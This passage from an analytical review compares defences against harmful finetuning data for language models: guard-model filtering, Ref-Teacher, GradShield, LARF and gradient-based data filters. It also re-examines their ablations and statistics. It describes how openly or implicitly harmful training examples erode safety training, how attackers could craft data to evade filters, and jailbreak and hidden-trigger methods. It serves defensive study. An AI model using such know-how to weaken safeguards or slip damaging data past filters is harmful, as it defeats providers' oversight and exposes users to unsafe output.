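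The advantage probably comes from starting with the base model. In the two-stage procedure, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 39.3% as the initial safety training grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Ham and colleagues also conclude that safety-trained weights are a poor starting point for learning a new task. Training on safety data and user data together also doubles the number of examples the model sees during finetuning, which could contribute.

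A provider could therefore filter with a tuned guard, finetune a base model on mixed data, and expect most of Ref-Teacher's benefit in both safety and accuracy. The provider would need access to a base model and enough safety data to turn it into a safe assistant in a single run. Before any safety training, Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to 74.6% of the test prompts, about the same as a safety-trained model finetuned on a file in which half or all of the examples are harmful.

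### The two versions' ablations disagree

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. Ham and colleagues removed the filter, the distillation or both, and measured the harmful score at p = 0.1:

| Parts used | First version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Distillation only | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Filtering only | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even the "neither" run trains the base model on safety examples, with ordinary refusals instead of the teacher's soft labels. It therefore appears to be the same setup as the base model with safety data, and its score of 2.0 in the revision is the same as the score in the motivating test.

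In both versions, filtering alone gets within 0.2 points of the full method. In the first version, the model with safety data but no filter is nearly as harmful as one with plain finetuning, and adding the filter lowers its score by 13.3 points. In the revision, safety data alone prevents most of the harm, and adding the filter lowers the score by only 1.4 points.

The effect of distillation also differs between the two versions. In the first, distillation alone lowers the harmful score by about a third. In the revision, it makes no measurable difference, since the scores of 2.0 and 2.2 correspond to 20 and 22 harmful answers out of 1,000.

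The revision does not explain the change. The researchers may have given the safety examples more weight in the training loss. That would explain why only the scores of the two runs without a filter changed much, since the extra weight would help the model resist harmful examples but make little difference once the filter had removed them. A test in the first version fits this explanation. With the filter on and the distillation temperature at 1, a fiftyfold increase in the weight of the safety loss left the harmful score between 0.5 and 1.3. But other changes to the training could have had the same effect.

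Ham and colleagues explain the benefit of their two parts through gradient conflicts, cases in which the safety data and the user data push the weights in opposing directions. They compared the two gradients over 300 training steps and counted how often their cosine similarity was negative. At p = 0.1 in the revision, the conflicts and the harmful scores do not move together:

| Parts used | Conflicting gradients (%) | Harmful score |
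|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36.8 | 2.0 |
| Distillation only | 34.0 | 2.2 |
| Filtering only | 36.5 | 0.6 |
| Both | 29.6 | 0.5 |

Filtering cuts the harmful score by more than two thirds but leaves the conflicts almost unchanged. Distillation reduces the conflicts a little without making the model safer. At this ratio, the filter probably helps simply because the model no longer trains on harmful answers. At p = 0.5, filtering does reduce conflicts, from 46.0% to 39.9%, so the proposed explanation may matter more in heavily contaminated files.

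### General instructions are an exception

On AlpacaEval, harmful scores still differed widely between methods with the tuned guard in place. Plain finetuning scored 46.5, Booster 57.9 and Ref-Teacher 2.4.

The revision also lists unfiltered scores for AlpacaEval, but these seem to come from the first version's runs, which the researchers scored differently, so they cannot show whether the filter helped or hurt. Ref-Teacher's 2.4 also appears in the first version, so its lead over the filtered defences may be partly due to the difference in scoring. The high scores for plain finetuning and Booster do not depend on that comparison, and they are far above the 1.0 to 2.2 that filtered defences averaged on mathematics problems.

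Harmful examples that the guard missed are an unlikely explanation. The harmful prompts come from BeaverTails for every task, and the guard classifies each example separately, so it should catch about as many of them among general instructions as among mathematics problems.

The harmless instructions themselves may be responsible. They teach the model to answer all kinds of open-ended requests, and nothing in the filtered data teaches it to refuse. A model trained on mathematics problems gets much less practice complying with general requests. Ref-Teacher would avoid the problem because it trains on safety examples at the same time.

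Other research shows that this can happen, but not that it happened here. In *DataShield* (2026), finetuning on 10,000 Alpaca examples severely weakened Qwen2.5's safety but did not obviously weaken Llama3's. Ham and colleagues applied their own safety training to a Llama3 base model, and the result may be less robust. If the explanation is right, a provider whose customers upload general instructions needs safety data as well as a filter.

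### One dataset for the filter, the test and the judge

The 98% figure also depends heavily on BeaverTails. Ham and colleagues took all their harmful prompts from that dataset and judged the answers with Beaver-Dam-7B, the moderation model that BeaverTails' creators trained on it.

The shared source makes filtering unusually easy. BeaverTails questions average fewer than 14 words, so a filter trained on them could distinguish them from GSM8K problems by length alone.

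A rough calculation shows how much the tuning could matter. Suppose that an untuned Llama Guard 3 catches 53% of BeaverTails prompts, the middle of the range that its F1 score implied, and that the harmful score depends only on how many harmful examples remain. Drawing straight lines between the scores for plain finetuning gives these estimates for a file of 1,000:

| Harmful ratio p | Harmful examples left | Estimated harmful score |
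|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 141 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 235 | 44 |

The average is about 20, so the untuned guard would account for a little under half of Ref-Teacher's gain. The same defences would then probably differ much more after filtering, because they would again face harmful data.

The judge's errors matter less for large differences in score than for small ones. Ji and colleagues tested their moderation model on answers from four language models to 140 provocative prompts, ten for each category, and it largely agreed with GPT-4 and with human reviewers. That agreement is good enough to distinguish a score of 36.8 from one of 1.7, but it is less convincing for 1.7 against 0.9, because what appears to be the same model had error rates of several per cent in the survey by Huang and colleagues. Its error rate on plain refusals must be lower, or no model could score 0.5,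 but it could still be slightly biased towards one style of answer.

Ref-Teacher was also safe on prompts from other sources. In the first version, Ham and colleagues used AutoDAN, a program that writes jailbreak prompts, on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. On these prompts, plain finetuning had a harmful score of 69.6, LDIFS had 61.9 and Ref-Teacher had 0.9. LDIFS had scored only 4.0 on ordinary BeaverTails prompts. The other methods had no filter in this test, so it does not show how much of the difference came from filtering.

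### A test without BeaverTails

GradShield's evaluation provides a check on different data. Hu and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, then tested it on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They filtered with Llama Guard as released and scored safety by refusal phrases and GPT-4.1 ratings, so neither the filter nor the scoring was fitted to the harmful data.

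Researchers compared the filters with SEAL, SafeInstruct, BackdoorAlign and Safe LoRA. BackdoorAlign trains on 11 safety examples that begin with a secret prefix, which the provider later adds to users' requests. Safe LoRA adjusts the weights after finetuning to undo changes that appear unsafe.

The harmful examples came from one of two sources. LATharm pairs harmful requests with answers that comply fully, while RTA consists of conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data and does much less damage:

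| Defence | Attack success rate, LATharm | Harmfulness rating (1–5), LATharm | Attack success rate, RTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0.04 | 1.16 | 0.04 |
| No defence | 0.98 | 4.96 | 0.16 |
| Safe LoRA | 0.99 | 4.97 | 0.18 |
| SEAL | 0.98 | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| SafeInstruct | 0.93 | 4.85 | 0.00 |
| BackdoorAlign | 0.84 | 4.44 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.75 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Llama Guard | 0.07 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
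| GradShield | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.06 |

On LATharm, the four defences that do not screen content barely help, with attack success rates of 0.84 to 0.99. Llama Guard alone achieves 94% of GradShield's improvement over no defence. This supports the result from the filtered baselines, using a different model and an untuned guard. The remaining gap is six answers out of 100, so it could be partly due to chance.

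Removing data protects the model only if the filter removes the right examples. OpenAI's moderation model achieves 24% of GradShield's safety improvement, presumably because it misses too many harmful examples. SEAL also selects data but has no effect here.

SafeInstruct's failure on LATharm doesn't necessarily contradict the success of safety data in Ham and colleagues' experiments, because the amounts of safety data were different. Hu and colleagues started from a safety-trained model and added 100 safety examples, one for each harmful example. Ham and colleagues probably used about five refusals for every harmful answer at p = 0.1, and those refusals responded to prompts from the same dataset as the test prompts.

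SafeInstruct did better on RTA than any filter, and BackdoorAlign came second. With 100 test prompts, the guard's improvement from 0.16 to 0.11 could easily be due to chance, as could the slightly worse result for OpenAI's moderation model. A small amount of safety data can apparently outweigh mild harmful data, which is harder to filter because less of it is openly harmful.

Hu and colleagues repeated the LATharm test with four other harmless tasks:

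| Harmless task | No defence | Best defence that does not screen content | OpenAI Moderation | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| ARC, easy | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| ARC, challenge | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

On all four tasks, BackdoorAlign was the best of the defences that do not screen content, and it beat OpenAI's moderation model on three of them. A provider with a weak filter could therefore do better with a different kind of defence.

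With the moderation model as the filter, the attack success rate also varied, from 0.52 when the harmless data was mathematics problems to 0.98 when it was easy science questions. The model classifies each example separately, and the harmful examples always came from LATharm, so it should have missed a similar number in each file. The damage from the missed examples evidently depends on the harmless data around them.

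## Does filtering help when no example looks harmful?

Some filters still help, mainly those that estimate how training on an example would change the model. A guardrail classifier scores only the example's content, so its protection is weaker and less predictable.

### Why harmless-looking data can weaken safety

Finetuning makes the answers in the training data more probable by changing weights that the model also uses for everything else. A long, eager answer about gardening contains nothing for a guardrail classifier to flag, but training on it might make refusals slightly less probable.

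Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The model may forget part of its safety training, or training for helpfulness may work against training for harmlessness. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects other explanations from recent research. Safety training may affect mainly the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, so small changes can undo it. Models may also drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, because pretraining used far more data. Several of these explanations may apply at once.

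In 2023 Qi and colleagues tested two kinds of finetuning data with no openly harmful content. First, they wrote ten examples that encouraged general obedience. After finetuning on them, both Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo carried out almost any harmful instruction. Second, they used ordinary public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. These also weakened safety, though less, so a customer can make a model less safe without intending to.

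He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that some harmless examples weaken a model's safety far more than others. They ranked harmless examples by how much more their gradients resembled those of harmful answers than those of refusals. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that finetuning on the 100 highest-ranked examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. If much of the damage comes from a small part of the data, a filter could in principle remove that part and keep the rest.

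### GradShield's test on implicit harm

Hu and colleagues mixed 100 implicitly harmful examples, of the kind that Qi and colleagues designed, with 1,000 dialogue summaries. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mixture with five random seeds. The table gives the mean and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across seeds:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmfulness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
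| Before finetuning | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| No defence | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 3.75 |
| Safe LoRA | 0.62 ± 0.29 | 3.27 |
| Llama Guard | 0.53 ± 0.25 | 2.98 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 1.92 |
| BackdoorAlign | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 1.37 |
| SafeInstruct (100 added safety examples) | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 1.24 |
| GradShield | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 1.01 |

When no example looks harmful, GradShield, which scores examples by their gradients, removes almost all of the damage. Llama Guard does much worse on this data than on the openly harmful LATharm data, where it brought the rate down to 0.07. SafeInstruct does better on this data, with a rate of 0.08 compared with 0.93 on LATharm. It adds safety examples and doesn't need to detect the harmful ones, which is an advantage when detection is hard.

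The spread between seeds makes some of these differences uncertain. With five runs, the standard error of each mean is the standard deviation divided by √5, which is about 0.11 for Llama Guard and 0.05 for no defence. The difference between their means is 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.12, so these runs are not enough to be confident that Llama Guard helped. OpenAI's moderation model clearly helped, since its improvement of 0.46 is almost six standard errors. GradShield's lead over SafeInstruct is only 0.07, but both results vary so little that the lead is probably real.

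A provider trains each customer's model only once, so the spread between runs matters as much as the mean. After filtering with Llama Guard, one run could easily end with an attack success rate near 0.3 and another near 0.8. BackdoorAlign's standard deviation is larger than its mean, which suggests that most runs were safe and at least one was not. For example, four runs at 0.04 and one at 0.41 would produce roughly the same mean and standard deviation.

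The moderation model's success is hard to explain. In a separate comparison, its scores for implicitly harmful examples looked no different from its scores for harmless data. But it must have flagged some of the 100 examples, because removing what it flagged helped so much. Hu and colleagues don't say how many examples each filter removed.

They also conclude that this data damages safety more than the openly toxic RTA conversations, which produced an attack success rate of only 0.16. But they trained on the implicit examples for five epochs instead of three and at three times the learning rate, so the heavier training may explain some of the difference.

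Ham and colleagues did not test filtering on data in which no example looks harmful. Their teacher reads only prompts, so it would probably keep examples whose prompts are harmless. The safety examples they mix into finetuning might still protect the model, as such examples do in SafeInstruct.

### How Layer-Aware Representation Filtering works

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF) specifically for data that looks harmless. It uses activations instead of gradients and has two stages. The first finds the layer that most affects refusals:

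1. The researchers collect 110 harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding verbs, such as one about killing time. A safety-trained model refuses some of them by mistake, so small changes to the model can easily change the number of refusals.
2. They strengthen one layer by multiplying its weights by 1 + α and count the refusals, c⁺. They then weaken the same layer by using 1 − α, and count again, c⁻.
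3. They compute (c⁺ − c⁻)/α for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2 and keep the larger value.
4. They repeat this for every layer from the 11th onwards and choose the layer with the highest value.

This was the 13th layer in Llama3 and Llama3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5. Llama3's highest value was 370, which corresponds to a difference of 37 refusals at α = 0.1 or 74 at α = 0.2.

The second stage scores the customer's data. It needs 100 harmful instructions, each with two answers, one that complies and one that refuses. The researchers average the chosen layer's activations over the compliant pairs to get u, and over the refusals to get s. They read each activation at the last token of the answer, so it can reflect the whole example. An uploaded example with activation r then gets the score

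score = cos(r, u) − cos(r, s)

Because cosine similarity ignores length, this is the same as

score = (r/|r|) · (u/|u| − s/|s|)

The vector in the second bracket points from refusal towards compliance. Both sets use the same instructions, so much of what u and s share, such as the subject matter, cancels out. The score therefore resembles Ham and colleagues' refusal feature, but it also takes the answer into account. Li and colleagues found that ranking by cos(r, u) alone was less accurate.

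Suppose that u = (4, 3) and s = (0, 5). An uploaded example with activation (5, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 to u and 0 to s, so it scores 0.8. One with activation (−3, 4) has a similarity of 0 to u and 0.8 to s, so it scores −0.8. LARF ranks all the examples in the file by score and removes the highest-scoring ones. It has no fixed threshold, so the provider must decide how many to remove.

### Does the ranking find the damaging examples?

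To test the ranking, Li and colleagues finetuned each model on only 1,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. If the ranking works, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples should damage safety much more than random ones, and the 1,000 lowest-scoring should do little harm. These are the percentages of harmful answers on HarmBench, one of three sets of harmful requests that they used:

| Model and data | Before finetuning | Random | LARF, lowest | LARF, highest | Bi-Anchoring, highest | GradSafe, highest |
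|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, Alpaca | 9.5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama3, Dolly | 9.5 | 39.3 | 5.5 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| Llama3.1, Alpaca | 3.5 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama3.1, Dolly | 3.5 | 51.0 | 1.0 | 85.0 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 6.0 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 31.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 6.0 | 36.0 | 9.5 | 86.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 |

Bi-Anchoring is Li and colleagues' name for the gradient method of He, Xia and Henderson. In 18 comparisons across all three sets of requests, LARF's highest-scoring examples were the most damaging 15 times, tied with Bi-Anchoring's once and were less damaging than GradSafe's twice.

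On Alpaca, the examples GradSafe rated safest did more damage to all three models than those it rated most dangerous. GradSafe ignores the answers, which probably matters more when the prompts are harmless.

The comparison with SEAL is unreliable. Its 18 results for the highest-ranked examples are identical to those for the lowest-ranked ones. This is very unlikely for opposite ends of a ranking, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

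LARF also needed much less compute. Ranking Alpaca with Llama3.1 took half an hour on one GPU, compared with three hours on four GPUs for Bi-Anchoring's gradients and six hours on eight GPUs for SEAL.

*DataShield*, a later filter, also works without gradients and uses the same kind of test with the same models and datasets. It ranks examples by how far they shift activations along a compliance direction, and it identified the most damaging examples in most settings.

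### What it means that Llama Guard 3 was the judge

In this test, the attack success rate is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe. Using a guard to score answers is consistent with its weakness as a filter, because the training examples look harmless, while an answer that explains how to write malware is the kind of content a guard is built to detect.

The percentages include the guard's errors, such as its tendency to mark harmful answers as safe when they contain a refusal phrase. They also aren't comparable with Hu and colleagues' rates, which count answers without refusal phrases. The same guard scored every method, so its errors can't easily explain the difference between 35.5% for LARF and 15.0% for random data. LARF's half-point lead over Bi-Anchoring in the same row is too small to be meaningful.

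Answer length could also affect the judge's verdicts. With Llama3, LARF's highest-scoring Alpaca answers averaged 354 tokens and its lowest-scoring ones 47. On Dolly, the lowest-scoring answers averaged 14. A model trained on such short answers may reply to a harmful request too briefly to say anything the judge would flag. Length, rather than a greater willingness to refuse, could therefore explain part of the difference between the two ends of the ranking.

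### Smaller gains when the filter removes data

A provider needs to know what happens when it removes the worst examples and trains on the rest. Li and colleagues tested this with 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and mathematics, removing 2,000 from each file. GPT-4o, rather than Llama Guard, rated the finetuned models' answers. The table gives the percentage with the worst rating:

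| Model | Task | Random removal | LARF | SEAL | Bi-Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | Code | 28.00 | 22.00 | 31.00 | 25.25 |
| Llama3 | Medicine | 29.25 | 28.75 | 27.75 | 32.75 |
| Llama3 | Mathematics | 18.75 | 18.00 | 19.50 | 18.00 |
| Llama3.1 | Code | 14.50 | 10.25 | 11.00 | 10.75 |
| Llama3.1 | Medicine | 11.00 | 10.25 | 18.00 | 20.50 |
| Llama3.1 | Mathematics | 14.50 | 14.50 | 15.75 | 16.50 |
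| Qwen2.5 | Code | 37.50 | 31.50 | 35.50 | 33.25 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medicine | 25.75 | 20.50 | 23.00 | 22.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | Mathematics | 26.25 | 25.50 | 25.50 | 25.50 |

LARF improves on random removal by 0 to 6 points, or 2.7 on average. SEAL and Bi-Anchoring gain nothing on average. The percentages are all multiples of 0.25, which implies about 400 test prompts and a standard error of around two points. LARF's four gains of less than one point could therefore be due to chance. The table has no results for models trained on the full files or for the original models, so we can't tell from it how much of the damage the filter prevented.

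The damage may come from so many of the examples that removing a fifth of them cannot prevent most of it. In the earlier test, 1,000 random Dolly examples raised Llama3's rate from 9.5% to 39.3%, so typical examples also weaken safety. The removal test also trained fewer of the model's weights, which may have left less damage to prevent.

The filter had almost no effect on task performance, which stayed within 0.7 points of random removal. On the medical questions, it also lowered the rate from 26.25% to 20.25% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only from 56.50% to 55.75% for Llama3-70B. Li and colleagues conclude that filtering alone can't fully prevent the loss of safety and recommend combining it with safer training methods.

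### Filtering a dataset of almost a million examples

Reddy and colleagues found a larger effect with gradients. They filtered Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 examples for turning language models into assistants. They compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe answers and removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely. They computed the gradients using only the last four transformer blocks of a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, so this took about an hour on eight GPUs.

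They then trained four models on the remaining data and attacked them with harmful requests followed by a computer-optimised string of characters. For comparison, they also removed a fifth of the data at random, by Bi-Anchoring, or by the safety scores of a language model that read each example. These are the attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | Full data | Random removal | Content judge | Bi-Anchoring | Reddy and colleagues |
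|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The content judge barely helps the three small models, while the new gradient filter lowers their jailbreak rates by 7 to 11 points. On the 8B model, the gradient filter lowers the rate by 4.7 points and the judge by 3.0, but removing examples at random lowers it by 2.0. The gradients all came from one small Qwen model, so a provider may not need to compute them on the model it is about to train. However, this test measures resistance to jailbreaks after training on a large general dataset, not the effect of a customer's file.

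The filter also removed about 40% of the examples from two parts of Tulu 3 that contain safety data. Some of these were plain refusals, which similarity methods often mistake for harmful examples. The models might have been even safer if the filter had kept them.

The two papers disagree about what damaging examples look like. LARF's highest-scoring examples tend to have long, point-by-point answers. Li and colleagues suggest that these work against the habit of answering harmful requests with a short refusal. Reddy and colleagues' filter more often removed simple coding tasks, arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code. The removed examples were clearly shorter in about half of the major subsets. Reddy and colleagues call their patterns only suggestive, and a provider could not yet replace either filter with a simple rule about style.

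### Deliberate evasion

A determined attacker can prepare data that passes a filter. Qi and colleagues expected attackers and moderation systems to keep adapting to each other. Later filters also have limits, which their developers acknowledge. GradShield does not cover hidden triggers or encoded text, and Ham and colleagues' filter may fail against attacks on the refusal feature. Li and colleagues note that LARF's ranking depends on the quality of its reference examples.

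These results on harmless-looking data apply mainly to customers who are not trying to get past the filters. The 100 examples in GradShield's test were designed to weaken a model's safety, but not to evade GradShield.

### Testing the finished model

Providers use filters to predict what training will do, but they can also measure it by testing the finetuned model on harmful requests. Nobody needs to know which examples caused the damage, so the test can detect damage from examples that every filter missed. A provider using Llama Guard could also use the test to learn whether a particular customer's model had turned out relatively safe or badly damaged.

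OpenAI, Microsoft and GradShield all use such a test to decide whether to release a model. If a model fails, the provider could add safety examples and train again, instead of only filtering more strictly or rejecting the job.

A small test can miss limited damage. If a model complies with 3% of harmful requests, a test with 100 independent requests finds no failures about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Plainly worded requests may also fail to reveal a loss of resistance to jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues warn that models with hidden triggers could be a problem for safety audits.

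A failed test can also help a provider find the cause. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after other researchers had finetuned them on insecure code. They compared the gradients of those answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where 50% would be chance. This method needs the finetuned model's harmful answers, so it works only after the damage has occurred.
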